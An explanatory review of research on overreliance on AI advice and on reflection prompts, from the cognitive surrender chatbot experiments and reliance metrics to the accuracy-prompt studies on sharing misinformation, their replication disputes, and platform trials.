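# Should AI Interfaces Make Users Reflect Before They Rely on High-Stakes Advice?

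## What is overreliance on AI advice, and how could an interface make users reflect?

Overreliance on AI advice means accepting the advice when it is wrong. For example, a man who takes a blood thinner asks a chatbot whether he can add ibuprofen for his back, the chatbot wrongly answers that the combination is safe, and he takes it. Researchers measure overreliance as the share of wrong advice that users accept. They measure the opposite error, underreliance, as the share of right advice that users reject. One proposed remedy for overreliance is the reflection prompt, which is any element that designers add to an interface to make users think before relying on the advice. It can range from a line of small print to a form that hides the AI's answer until users have written down their own.

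*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reliance, which is a behavior, from trust, which is a feeling, because people also follow a system for reasons that have little to do with trust, such as saving time. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for recording which answers people accepted.

Psychologists studied overreliance in cockpits and hospitals long before chatbots. They called it automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it and to miss what the machine does not flag. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on biased hiring software, takes the standard definition from Mosier and colleagues, which covers both tendencies. Following a wrong instruction is a commission error, while overlooking a problem because the machine raised no alarm is an omission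 error. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with prescribing software, found both. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, incorrect alerting raised them by 86.6%, and participants missed more errors when the software gave no alert than a control group did with no software. A prompt attached to a piece of advice cannot prevent omission errors, because in those cases no advice appears.

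No agreed threshold makes a decision high-stakes, but it matters how large the possible harm is, whether it can be undone, and who suffers it. Unlike a fatal dose, a bad code change can often be undone before release. Article 7 of the European Union's AI Act, which governs additions to the law's list of high-risk uses, makes reversibility a criterion. Under the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. Securiti's *Article 7*, a compliance vendor's summary of the provision, also lists the vulnerability of people who have less power or knowledge than the system's user. Patients and legal clients are often in that position, since they live with the results of advice shown to their doctor or lawyer.

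The same law mentions automation bias by name. Its rule on human oversight, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that lets overseers stay aware that they may rely on the output too much or without thinking. The high-risk rules for the uses in the Act's Annex III take effect on 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*. Awareness is a modest aim, because a person can know about automation bias and still accept a wrong answer. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, objects that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias.

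### The cognitive surrender experiments

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three preregistered experiments to measure how often people accept wrong answers from a modern chatbot, with 1,372 participants in the pooled data. Everyone attempted seven puzzles designed to bring a wrong answer to mind at once. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge explains the test with the classic example, in which a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Most people think of 10p for the ball, but the correct answer is 5p.

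In the first experiment, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on others, at random, always with a short, confident explanation. Participants opened the chat on a little over half of the puzzles. When they opened it and the advice was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, the adoption of AI output with minimal scrutiny. People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77.0% against 65.3%), although about half of its answers were wrong.

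The 79.8% covers only the puzzles on which people chose to ask the chatbot. Across all the puzzles where the available advice was wrong, the figure is nearer 42%. The planted error was also a mistake that many people make unaided, so some of those who "followed" the chatbot would have given the same answer without it. The accuracy figures are more reliable because the study randomized who got a chatbot and when it erred. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while people with a chatbot solved 31.5% when the available advice was wrong.

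In a second experiment, with 485 people, half had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit lowered accuracy but barely changed how often people followed wrong advice (72.3% with the limit, 74.6% without). The third experiment, with 450 people, was meant to make participants more careful. One group earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they were right.

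| | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Correct, unaided | Correct, AI right | Correct, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 92.7% | 20.2% | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, control group | 87.6% | 20.0% | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 92.2% | 42.3% | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

*The two columns on advice count only puzzles on which the participant opened the chat.*

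Pay and feedback more than doubled the rejection of wrong advice, and acceptance of right advice rose too. So people can get better at telling right advice from wrong without becoming more suspicious of all advice, which is what a reflection prompt is supposed to achieve. But the group given pay and feedback still followed wrong advice more than half the time. With wrong advice, they scored about 19 points lower than they had unaided, compared with 12 points lower for the control group, though these baselines are rough because each participant solved only one puzzle unaided. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the pay from that of the feedback. An interface can rarely offer such feedback, because a chatbot that could immediately identify its answer as wrong could usually have avoided giving it.

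In the pooled data, participants who trusted AI more suffered more from its errors, and those with a higher need for cognition, a measured inclination to engage in and enjoy effortful thinking, suffered less. The experiments used brain-teasers, which are very different from the decisions doctors make on a ward round. In Dolan's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (2026), an article for the news site PsyPost, Shaw calls the experiments "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" of AI use, and adds that using AI can improve judgment in many settings.

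*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five later experiments on this willingness, which is closer to professional caution. The experiments asked 3,132 people about obscure visual details in films, with questions chosen so that the AI's answers were nearly always wrong. In the first, people declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI, but only 6% when they could consult it. In another, with nothing at stake, access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9.

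Two of the variations bear on interface design. Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants ten cents for each correct answer, deducted ten cents for each wrong one, and reminded them of this before every question. Among people with AI access, refusals to answer rose from 2% to 8% and correct answers from 11% to 16%, a small improvement given that money was at stake. The last experiment displayed the advice automatically instead of waiting for a request. Refusals without money at stake fell from 35% to 1%, a drop similar to the earlier one, so making people click to see the advice had not protected them by itself.

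The film questions provide little evidence of how often current systems err, since stronger models that the researchers tried, including GPT-5.5, often answered all but the hardest question correctly. The experiments measure how people behave when a system errs, and it is not obvious that better models help with that. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that better models may make it worse, because their remaining mistakes are more convincing. This is plausible but has not yet been measured.

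### From a disclaimer to deciding first

The screens below are invented examples of what an interface might show the man with the blood thinner, in rough order of how much each requires of him.

| Reflection prompt | What he has to do | Example screen |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | Nothing | Permanent small print under the chat box: "This assistant can make mistakes." |
| Accuracy prompt | Nothing, though he may pause | A line above the answer: "Before you act on this, ask yourself whether it is accurate." |
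| Confidence signal | Read it and weigh it | A label beside the answer: "Low confidence. Check with a pharmacist." |
| Question to answer | Type a reply | "Which of your other medicines could interact with ibuprofen?" The answer stays blurred until he writes something. |
| Delay | Wait | "Your answer will appear in 20 seconds. What do you already know about these two medicines?" |
| Deciding first | Commit himself | "Do you think this combination is safe? Yes / No / Not sure." The AI's answer appears after he chooses. |

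The last three are cognitive forcing functions, reflection prompts that make the user act or wait before continuing. The ranking is approximate. For example, a 20-second delay takes more patience than a one-word reply but may produce less thought, since the user can spend it looking at another tab.

These designs rest on different guesses about why people accept wrong advice. An accuracy prompt makes sense if users could spot the error but aren't paying attention, but it does nothing for a man who doesn't know how ibuprofen affects bleeding. A confidence signal is the only item in the table that carries information about the particular answer, since a disclaimer looks the same beside a good answer and a dangerous one. In principle, the signal can show him which answers to doubt, but only if the system's confidence tracks its accuracy. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction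 with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) identifies poor calibration as the persistent weakness of such signals. Deciding first gives the user something to compare the advice with. Shaw also recommends forming an answer first, then using the AI to challenge it, to anyone who wants to protect their own critical thinking.

Making users pause may not be enough to stop them from accepting false advice. Liu and colleagues planted plausible falsehoods in a chatbot's replies and recorded the clicks and keystrokes of 77 people who used it for a quiz, a summary and a travel plan. The people who relied on it most tended to skip the task instructions and paste whole sections of its text. Some of them hesitated over a false statement, but accepted it after asking the chatbot a follow-up question. A reflection prompt that only sends people back to the same source adds a step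 without helping them catch the error.

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experimental papers, Raees and Papangelis (2026) list cognitive forcing, or making people think, among the interventions with a positive influence. Liu and colleagues, however, warn that it adds mental effort and risks underreliance. The risk of underreliance makes the choice of measure important.

### Why overreliance alone is a poor measure

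Suppose an AI is right in 85 of 100 cases, and users who reject its advice decide correctly when the advice is wrong but not when it is right. A designer adds a reflection prompt and counts the results.

| | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted, of 15 | 12 | 9 |
| Overreliance | 80% | 60% |
| Right answers rejected, of 85 | 5 | 12 |
| Underreliance | 6% | 14% |
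| Correct decisions, of 100 | 83 | 79 |

Overreliance falls by a quarter because, in every hundred cases, the prompt leads users to reject three wrong answers they would otherwise have accepted. But it also leads them to reject seven right answers, so they make four more mistakes overall. Reporting only the drop in overreliance would make the prompt look like a success.

The arithmetic is general. Write *p* for the share of cases in which the AI is right, *o* for overreliance and *u* for underreliance. Then

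share of correct decisions = *p*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *o*).

When *p* is 0.85, each percentage point of added underreliance cancels the gain from almost six points of reduced overreliance, because right answers are much more common than wrong ones. A user who accepted everything without reading it would have an overreliance rate of 100% and would make 85 correct decisions, more than in either column of the table. This doesn't prove that the prompt is a bad idea. If a missed error can kill and a needless rejection only leads to a phone call to the pharmacist, 79 correct decisions may be the better result. That depends on how serious each kind of error is, which the overreliance rate doesn't measure.

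The example also overstates the prompt's benefit by assuming that everyone who rejects wrong advice then answers correctly. People can do that only if they have the time and knowledge to find a better answer. In Shaw and Nave's pooled data, people who opened the chat and saw a wrong answer rejected it and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still answered wrongly 7.1% of the time. About a quarter of the rejections therefore still ended in a wrong answer. Under the 30-second limit, the figures were 6.2% and 13.8%, so most rejections did.

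Counting how often people accept wrong advice also counts people the advice did not mislead, because, as in the bat-and-ball example, they had already reached the same wrong answer alone. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know what each person thought before seeing the advice. Two measures that Raees and Papangelis trace to Schemmer and colleagues use this first decision. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched when they began wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people kept their answer when they began right and the AI was wrong. A good prompt would raise relative self-reliance without lowering relative AI reliance.

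However, to collect a first decision, researchers must ask people to decide before they see the advice, which is the most demanding reflection prompt in the list of screens. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 papers, and 20 of them used this procedure. Much of the laboratory evidence on reliance therefore comes from people who had already thought about the decision themselves, so it may well understate how readily people accept wrong advice from an ordinary chatbot, which answers first.

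## Do accuracy prompts reduce the sharing of false news, and do the results replicate?

Psychologists developed accuracy prompts to stop people from sharing false news on social media. Their experiments used headlines, not AI advice, but they test the assumption behind any accuracy prompt, which is that people could spot a falsehood if they paid attention.

### Why people share headlines they would not believe

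People may share a false headline because they believe it, because it helps their party even though they doubt it, or because they never asked themselves whether it was true. Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, call these explanations confusion, preference and inattention, and they favor inattention. They propose that most people want to share only accurate news and can often recognize it, but social media draws their attention to other things, such as pleasing followers or showing which side they are on.

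Researchers can distinguish between the explanations by reminding people about accuracy without revealing which headlines are true. The reminder should change what people share only if they had not been thinking about accuracy. It should not help people who already believe the false headlines or affect people who don't care whether the headlines are false.

The team began by showing 1,015 Americans 36 headlines from social media, half of them true and half false. Some participants, chosen at random, judged whether each headline was accurate, while the rest said whether they would consider sharing it. Those judging accuracy rated true headlines as accurate 55.9 percentage points more often than false ones. Those deciding what to share were only 5.9 points more likely to consider sharing true headlines than false ones, but 19.3 points more likely to consider sharing headlines that suited their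 politics than ones that didn't. For example, only 15.7% of Republicans asked about accuracy believed a headline about 500 "migrant caravaners" arrested with suicide vests, but 51.1% of Republicans asked about sharing would consider sharing it.

When the researchers then asked how important it is to share only accurate content, the most common answer was "extremely important". This is weak evidence against the preference explanation, since few people would tell a researcher that they don't mind sharing false content. The premise that people can recognize false news has stronger support. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) of 194,438 participants in 40 countries, found that people asked directly rate true news as more accurate than false news that fact-checkers have debunked. The difference was 1.12 standard deviations,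 which is large by the standards of psychology.

### How a survey experiment works

The best-known test of an accuracy prompt took place in the first days of the pandemic. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* (Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues, 2020) randomly assigned 856 American adults who used Facebook or Twitter to a control group or a treatment group. Each person in the treatment group judged whether one headline unrelated to COVID-19 or politics was accurate, a step the control group skipped. The researchers presented this task as a pretest of materials so that participants would not guess its purpose and try to please them.

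Everyone then saw the same 30 headlines about COVID-19 in random order, 15 true and 15 false, laid out like Facebook posts. Participants rated how likely they would be to share each headline, on a six-point scale from "extremely unlikely" to "extremely likely". Nobody told them which headlines were false or mentioned accuracy again.

The main outcome was sharing discernment, the difference between a person's willingness to share true headlines and false ones. Someone who would share 9 of the 15 true headlines and 3 of the 15 false ones scores 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, while someone who would share everything or nothing scores zero. Discernment reflects both the failure to share true headlines and the sharing of false ones, just as counting underreliance alongside overreliance captures both kinds of error. A prompt that made people equally reluctant to share true and false headlines would reduce the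 spread of false news, but it would not raise their discernment.

Without the prompt, people were about as willing to share false headlines as true ones. With it, their discernment, the gap between their willingness to share true and false headlines, was 2.8 times as large. This "nearly tripled" figure became famous, but the gap was very small to begin with. On a scale from 0 ("extremely unlikely" to share) to 100 ("extremely likely"), the prompt widened it by 3.9 points, which implies a rise from about 2 points to about 6.

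Pennycook and colleagues used the same procedure with political headlines in their 2021 paper. In two experiments, with 727 and 780 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, the prompt raised discernment by 5.3 and 6.5 points, roughly doubling it. People became less willing to share false headlines, while their willingness to share true ones did not change. Another experiment, with 1,268 people matched to the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and region, found a gain of 5.4 points. One group in that experiment rated how funny a headline was instead of how accurate, and their sharing did not improve, so the effect does not come just from rating something first.

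In all three experiments, the prompt reduced sharing most for the headlines that other people had found least believable (correlations ranged from 0.61 to 0.71). This is good evidence for the inattention theory, because people seem to be applying doubts they already had. It also means the prompt can do little about false headlines that sound true.

In a further experiment with 710 people, the researchers tried to measure how much each explanation contributes. Participants in the treatment group judged the accuracy of every headline immediately before deciding whether to share it. Comparing them with the control group, the researchers attributed 51.2% of the willingness to share false headlines to inattention, 33.1% to confusion and 15.8% to preference. The estimate for inattention may be too high, because people who have just marked a headline as false may be embarrassed to say they would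 share it, and the method counts that reluctance as restored attention.

### The replication dispute

Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021), in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, repeated the COVID-19 experiment as part of SCORE, a large program that checks published findings by running the studies again. They kept the original procedure but replaced some outdated headlines with new ones that the original researchers supplied. Under the program's rules, the replication could have up to two rounds. The first had to include enough people for a 90% chance of detecting an effect three-quarters as large as the original, and the second would follow only if the first failed.

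The team found no statistically significant effect in the first round, with 701 people. The estimated gain in discernment was half a point, well within what chance would produce (p = .67; the conventional threshold is below .05). The team then recruited 882 more people. In the pooled sample of 1,583, the prompt raised discernment by 1.5 points, to 1.4 times the level in the control group (p = .017).

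Looking at the data twice raises the chance of a false positive, and the researchers did not correct for this. A strict correction would halve the significance threshold to .025. The main result would still be significant, but the team's second method of estimating the same effect gives a p-value of .026, just above the threshold. A Bayesian test found the data only about 1.7 times as likely if the prompt works as if it does not. Roozenbeek and colleagues describe the effect as about half the size of the original, but it was closer to two-fifths when measured by the gains in points (1.5 against 3.9).

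They suggest several reasons for the smaller effect. By the time of the replication, people had lived with COVID-19 misinformation for longer and may have become better at recognizing it. Discernment in the control group was higher than in the original study, which fits this explanation. The participants also came from a different survey panel.

Roozenbeek and colleagues also objected that the original paper did not mention a prediction in its preregistration, the plan that researchers file before collecting data. The original team had predicted that the prompt would make people less willing to share false headlines, but the published gain in discernment came from greater willingness to share true ones. The planned analysis used discernment, so the team had not switched to a more flattering measure. Still, a platform trying to stop a dangerous rumor needs to know whether a prompt reduces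 the sharing of rumors or increases the sharing of reliable news. The replication, like the 2021 experiments, found less sharing of false headlines and no clear change for true ones.

Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, addressed replication with an internal meta-analysis of 20 survey experiments that their own group had run in the United States between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants. Most of the experiments asked participants to judge the accuracy of a single headline, while others asked how important accuracy was to them, showed a short video or gave tips for spotting false news.

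On the 100-point scale, the prompts lowered willingness to share false headlines by 3.4 points from a baseline of 34.1, a relative fall of 10%. Willingness to share true headlines hardly changed. Discernment, the gap between the two, rose by 3.8 points from a baseline of 5.3, a relative increase of 72%. These figures all describe the same modest effect. If ratings were probabilities of sharing, a person who saw 100 false headlines would share about 31 of them instead of 34.

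An internal meta-analysis is a good way to check whether a group has published only its successful experiments. Pennycook and Rand's group had not published 11 of the 20 experiments, and the effect was still clear with those included. Pennycook and Rand also analyzed every experiment the same way, which prevented them from choosing whichever method made each result look best.

The meta-analysis cannot settle whether other researchers would find the same effect, because it pools 20 of the group's own experiments. If the group's headlines or survey design inflate the effect, pooling makes the estimate more precise but leaves it inflated. The researchers fixed their rules for including experiments before running the meta-analysis, but they did not preregister them, and by then they had already published several of the results. Adding the replication by Roozenbeek and colleagues made little difference,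 as one would expect, because it added only 1,583 people to almost 27,000. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, concludes that the overall effect is small and notes that it did not appear in every study in the pool.

The two groups also reached opposite results on how the prompt's effect varies with attention. In the replication, the prompt had no detectable effect on people who passed all three attention checks, which raised the suspicion that it works only on people who are clicking through a survey carelessly. The internal meta-analysis found a clear effect among people who passed at least half the checks and none among the third who failed most of them. The second result comes from many more people and is easier to believe, because someone who isn't reading the survey won't read the prompt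 either. It is not conclusive, because the checks came after the prompt, so the prompt could have affected how carefully people read.

### Evidence from outside the two groups

Calianos, Seo and colleagues (2024), a group of undergraduates and the Dartmouth political scientist Brendan Nyhan, tested the prompt independently in *Reducing Affective Polarization Does Not Affect False News Sharing or Truth Discernment*. They mainly studied whether people share less false news when they feel less hostile toward the other party, and found no evidence that they do. They also asked half the participants the usual question about one headline. Among the 785 participants who used Facebook or Twitter and shared political news, the question raised discernment by 2.8 points out of 100.

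However, the team had preregistered a broader sample that included people who share only other kinds of news, and in that sample the prompt had no effect. Calianos and colleagues reasonably point out that people who never share political news can only guess how they would behave, and that Pennycook and colleagues had excluded them too. But they made the change after preregistering, and none of the effects remained significant once they corrected for the number of tests. This result alone would not persuade a skeptic, though the effect is similar in size to the others.

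| Experiment | Participants | Gain in discernment (points out of 100) | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennycook and colleagues, COVID-19 headlines (2020) | 856 | 3.9 | 180% |
| Pennycook and colleagues, political headlines (2021), first experiment | 727 | 5.3 | 100% |
| Pennycook and colleagues, political headlines (2021), second experiment | 780 | 6.5 | 140% |
| Roozenbeek and colleagues, first round | 701 | 0.5 (not significant) | – |
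| Roozenbeek and colleagues, both rounds | 1,583 | 1.5 | 40% |
| Pennycook and Rand, 20 experiments | 26,863 | 3.8 | 72% |
| Calianos and colleagues, people who share political news | 785 | 2.8 | – |

*The gains convert each paper's results to a scale from 0 (extremely unlikely to share) to 100 (extremely likely to share).*

The effect seems real but small, probably between one and four points for an ordinary sample of Americans. The largest gains come from the original group's early experiments on Mechanical Turk, and the internal meta-analysis also found larger effects on that platform than in more representative samples. The relative figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect because they depend heavily on the baseline. A gain of 3.9 points appears as 180% in one row, while a larger gain of 5.3 points appears as 100% in the next.

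These numbers measure what people say they would share. The original researchers cite evidence that headlines people say they would share get more shares on Twitter, and they ran a field experiment there. Still, a survey answer has no consequences for the respondent and doesn't show the headline to anyone else.

Ceylan, Anderson and Wood also challenged accuracy prompts in 2023, arguing that much sharing is habitual and that people who share news automatically will not stop because a prompt mentions accuracy. Transparent Replications tried to reproduce their experiment's results from the original data and code and found many problems, which it described in *Report #12*. In a later exchange with the researchers, *TR Team response PNAS Sharing of misinformation paper* (2025), the team argued that the study probably had too few participants to support its main claim. That claim requires evidence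 that the prompt's effect on discernment differs between habitual and occasional sharers, which takes far more data than showing that a prompt has an effect. The researchers replied that power calculations are unreliable for their type of statistical model. Habit may still matter, but this experiment is weak evidence that it makes accuracy prompts ineffective.

### Do the prompts work for Republicans?

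Accuracy prompts would be of limited use in the United States if they worked only for Democrats, because much of the research on misinformation there concerns content from the political right. The 2021 experiments found that the prompts improved discernment in both parties, by 6.9 points among Democrats and 3.5 among Republicans. Roozenbeek and colleagues found a significant effect among Democrats and none among Republicans. This does not show that the parties differ, because a small effect can easily be significant in one group but not the other, and a direct test found no significant difference. In 2022 a group led by Sander van der Linden, a coauthor of the replication, wrote to the journal *Psychological Science* that the prompts had "little to no effect" on Republicans.

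The two sides then analyzed the data together in what Martel and colleagues (2024) call an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree agree on a joint test. *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines* pools 21 experiments with 27,828 participants and reports 70 versions of the analysis, which vary the definition of a Republican or conservative, the participants excluded and the kinds of prompt counted. Joint analysis with many versions is a good way to handle a dispute in which each side suspects that the other's answer depends on its choice of method.

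In all 70 versions, the prompts improved discernment among Republicans and conservatives, which contradicts the claim of little to no effect. In half of them, the effect was significantly smaller for Republicans than for Democrats. This difference was clearest for the single-headline question, which one of the teams had named in advance as a critical test, and less consistent for other prompts and other definitions of partisanship.

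Fleischman (2024), in *Collaboration finds accuracy 'nudges' decrease misinformation-sharing on both sides*, reports that across the versions, sharing of false headlines fell by 3.3% to 14.6% among Republicans and by 7.6% to 19.1% among Democrats. With a baseline like the one in the internal meta-analysis, these relative falls would be about 1 to 5 percentage points for Republicans and 3 to 7 for Democrats. Pennycook told Fleischman that it was still "pretty ambiguous" whether the effect is really smaller for Republicans, and that the two teams did not reach agreement on this.

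The collaboration settled a dispute about how to analyze the experiments, but it added little new evidence. It pooled only one more experiment than the internal meta-analysis did, and the two sets presumably overlap heavily. Any weakness in the original experiments would therefore affect all 70 versions of the analysis.

### Other countries

Outside the United States, the results are less consistent. FORRT's *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, a page in an open-science group's catalogue of replications, lists two attempts to repeat the 2020 experiment and classifies both as mixed. One is the replication by Roozenbeek and colleagues. In the other, Gavin and colleagues found no effect among 1,049 people in Kyrgyzstan and mixed results among 703 people in India and 829 in the United States.

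*Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents* (Arechar, Allen and colleagues, 2023) is the largest international test, with 34,286 participants. Each person saw ten true and ten false headlines about COVID-19. Some judged the headlines' accuracy. Others said which they would share, either with no intervention, after an accuracy prompt, or after reading tips for spotting false news. The prompt improved the quality of sharing overall but, according to the American Psychological Association's statement, not in countries where people believed more of the misinformation. This is what one would expect from the inattention theory, since thinking about accuracy does not help a person who is convinced that a false headline is true.

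Two researchers have since reanalyzed the data from the 16 countries. Pit (2025), in *Accuracy prompts increase discrimination ability in news sharing*, found that the prompt made people better at sharing true headlines while holding back false ones, and also less willing to share headlines in general. Converted into probabilities, Pit's estimates imply that a typical participant's chance of being willing to share a false headline fell from about 35% to 29%, while the chance for a true headline fell only from about 63% to 61%.

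Pit also checked whether the headlines matched each participant's attitude to COVID-19 vaccines. People were more willing to share headlines that matched, and were worse at telling true from false among them. This effect of attitude was much stronger than the effect of the accuracy prompt, and the prompt did not reduce it.

In *Facilitating better sharing quality of COVID-related headlines*, Plank (2026) used a different statistical approach and found that the prompt and the tips reduced sharing by similar amounts, especially for false headlines. The reanalyses agree, so the original result is unlikely to have depended on one choice of method. However, they use the same participants and headlines, so they are not replications.

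### Sharing is different from believing

Most of these experiments measure what people would share, which is weak evidence of what they believe. A prompt may stop someone from sharing a headline by reminding her that she doubts it, without changing her belief. In 2024, Pennycook and colleagues reported that accuracy prompts alone did not improve people's ability to tell true from false.

The inattention theory can explain this result. To measure belief, researchers ask people whether a headline is accurate, and that question already directs their attention to accuracy, so a prompt beforehand adds little. In the first study of the 2021 paper, participants who were asked to judge accuracy rated true headlines as accurate almost 56 percentage points more often than false ones, without any prompt.

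Other interventions try to teach people something. *Combating misinformation*, a megastudy (a large experiment that compares many interventions under the same conditions), tested nine of them on 33,233 Americans, using true, false and misleading headlines about health and politics. The researchers list accuracy prompts, digital literacy tips, debunking and inoculation, which means teaching people about misleading techniques before they meet them. A wide variety of the interventions improved discernment in both belief and sharing. Testing them under the same conditions matters because experiments with different headlines are hard to compare. In the internal meta-analysis, for example, prompts worked better on headline sets where people's discernment was poor to begin with. The megastudy also weakens any claim that inattention is the whole problem, since interventions that work in different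 ways can help.

A prompt can also change how people react to a falsehood without changing how many believe it. In *User Interface Designs to Address Cancer Misinformation*, a randomized trial from 2026, prompts made participants more willing to flag false posts about cancer and less willing to like them. Participants who saw prompts were "somewhat to moderately" willing to flag the posts, compared with "slightly" willing for those who saw none. Adding a social cue to the prompt did not change either response.

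Overreliance on AI advice is usually more like believing a false headline than sharing one. For example, the man on a blood thinner takes the ibuprofen because he thinks the chatbot is right.

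## How large and lasting are the effects in real use, and do they carry over to AI advice?

Researchers have also tested accuracy prompts on people sharing real posts during ordinary social media use. The prompts reduced the sharing of poor-quality news here too, but by less than expected from the surveys.

### The Twitter message experiment

The last experiment in the 2021 paper by Pennycook and colleagues tested the single-headline question on Twitter. The team looked for people who had retweeted links to Breitbart or Infowars, two right-wing sites that fact-checkers rate as highly untrustworthy. Twitter let an account send private messages only to its followers, so the researchers created accounts with harmless names such as "CookingBot", followed these people and waited for them to follow back. About 8% did. After the team filtered out likely bots and people who posted too little news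 to study, 5,379 users remained.

Each user received a message that thanked them for following and asked how accurate one non-political headline was. The researchers randomized the date of each message so they could compare what users shared in the 24 hours after receiving it with what users who had not yet received one shared during the same period.

They scored each news site from 0 to 1 using fact-checkers' ratings, which gave Infowars 0.02, Breitbart 0.16, Fox News 0.39 and the *New York Times* 0.93. Before the message, the sites these users linked to averaged 0.34. The message raised that average by 0.007, an increase of 2.1%, or 4.8% counting only the days on which people would have posted. The gap between Breitbart's score and Fox News's is more than 30 times as large as this increase.

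The message improved plain retweets, which made up 72% of the posts, but not posts to which people had added their own words. This fits the inattention theory, since writing a comment takes more thought than pressing a button. The result held in 82% of the 192 ways the team analyzed the data. However, the comparison group received no message, so it is unclear whether the mention of accuracy mattered or whether any message about news from a near-stranger would have made people more careful about what they posted.

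### Advertisements on Facebook and Twitter

*Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin, Garro and colleagues, 2024) describes two much larger trials that delivered the prompts as advertisements. Researchers at Meta ran the first on 33,043,471 American Facebook users in early 2023. Over three weeks, the treatment group saw an average of 3.2 accuracy ads in slots where the control group saw ordinary ones. Some gave tips for thinking critically before sharing, one was a nine-second video that encouraged people to "check for accuracy", and others asked how important accuracy was or said that most Americans care about it. The researchers checked whether each person shared any misinformation in the hour after the first ad. They used fact-checkers, a panel of users and Facebook's classifier to identify misinformation.

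Among people who had shared misinformation in the week before the trial, the ads lowered the probability of sharing more within the hour by 2.6%, from 2.19% to 2.13%. The treatment group contained about 1.06 million of these recent sharers, so the ads stopped roughly 600 of them from sharing misinformation in that hour, or one in 1,750. The ads had no detectable effect on the other 93.5% of the sample.

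Many people probably never noticed the ads. After the campaign, Meta asked some users whether they had thought about the accuracy of Facebook posts in the past 14 days. In the control groups, between 38% and 48% said yes, and the ads raised that share by only one to three percentage points. The average effect may therefore be small because many people scrolled past the ads, even if the effect was larger on the few who read them.

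Academics ran the Twitter trial in 2021 and 2022, pooling three experiments with 75,763 active users who had recently shared links to low-quality news sites, tweets about the "deep state" or hashtags from a Canadian protest against COVID-19 rules. They showed the treatment group about three silent video ads a day for 8 to 22 days. The treatment group retweeted 3.7% less low-quality content than the control group. Only about 60% of the treatment group saw any of the ads, and Lin and colleagues estimate a 6.3% reduction among those who did.

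The Twitter result is less certain than the Facebook one. The figure of 75,763 excludes a fourth experiment, in which the ads had no significant effect on 81,290 users who were less active and had not recently shared low-quality news. When all four experiments are pooled, the reduction shrinks to 0.8% and is no longer significant. Lin and colleagues argue that a prompt cannot reduce sharing among people who were not going to share such news, and the Facebook data support this. But they decided how to combine the experiments only after collecting all the data. They also found no effect on a measure they had preregistered, the proportion of a person's retweets that linked to low-quality sites.

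| Trial | People | Prompt | Outcome | Relative change | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter messages | 5,379 | One private message | Quality of news sites shared in 24 hours (0 to 1) | +2.1% | 0.340 to 0.347 |
| Facebook ads, all users | 33,043,471 | One ad | Shared misinformation within an hour | −1.8% | 0.213% to 0.209% |
| Facebook ads, recent sharers | 2,128,311 | One ad | Shared misinformation within an hour | −2.6% | 2.19% to 2.13% |
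| Facebook ads, recent sharers | 2,128,311 | About three ads | Shared misinformation within three weeks | None detected | 72.5% in both groups |
| Twitter ads, recent sharers | 75,763 | About three ads a day | Low-quality content retweeted | −3.7% | – |
| Twitter ads, less active users | 81,290 | About three ads a day | Low-quality content retweeted | None detected | – |

*The absolute changes for Facebook are calculated from the trial's published counts and regression results.*

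These reductions are smaller than the 10% fall in willingness to share false headlines typically found in surveys. This is expected because everyone in a survey sees the prompt and the researchers know exactly which headlines are false. The effects are similar in size to those of other online advertising. They could also matter more than they appear to, because when someone does not share a post, her followers cannot pass it on. Pennycook and colleagues found in computer simulations that networks can amplify the effect considerably in this way, but neither advertising trial measured this amplification.

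### Prompts that platforms built in

Platforms have also put prompts into their own interfaces, where they are harder to miss than an ad. In 2020 Twitter began asking people if they wanted to read an article before retweeting it when they had not opened it. Facebook later introduced a similar prompt. Twitter announced that people opened articles 40% more often after seeing its prompt, and that some then decided not to retweet. The announcement described no randomized comparison, and its figures are about reading, so they do not show whether people shared fewer falsehoods.

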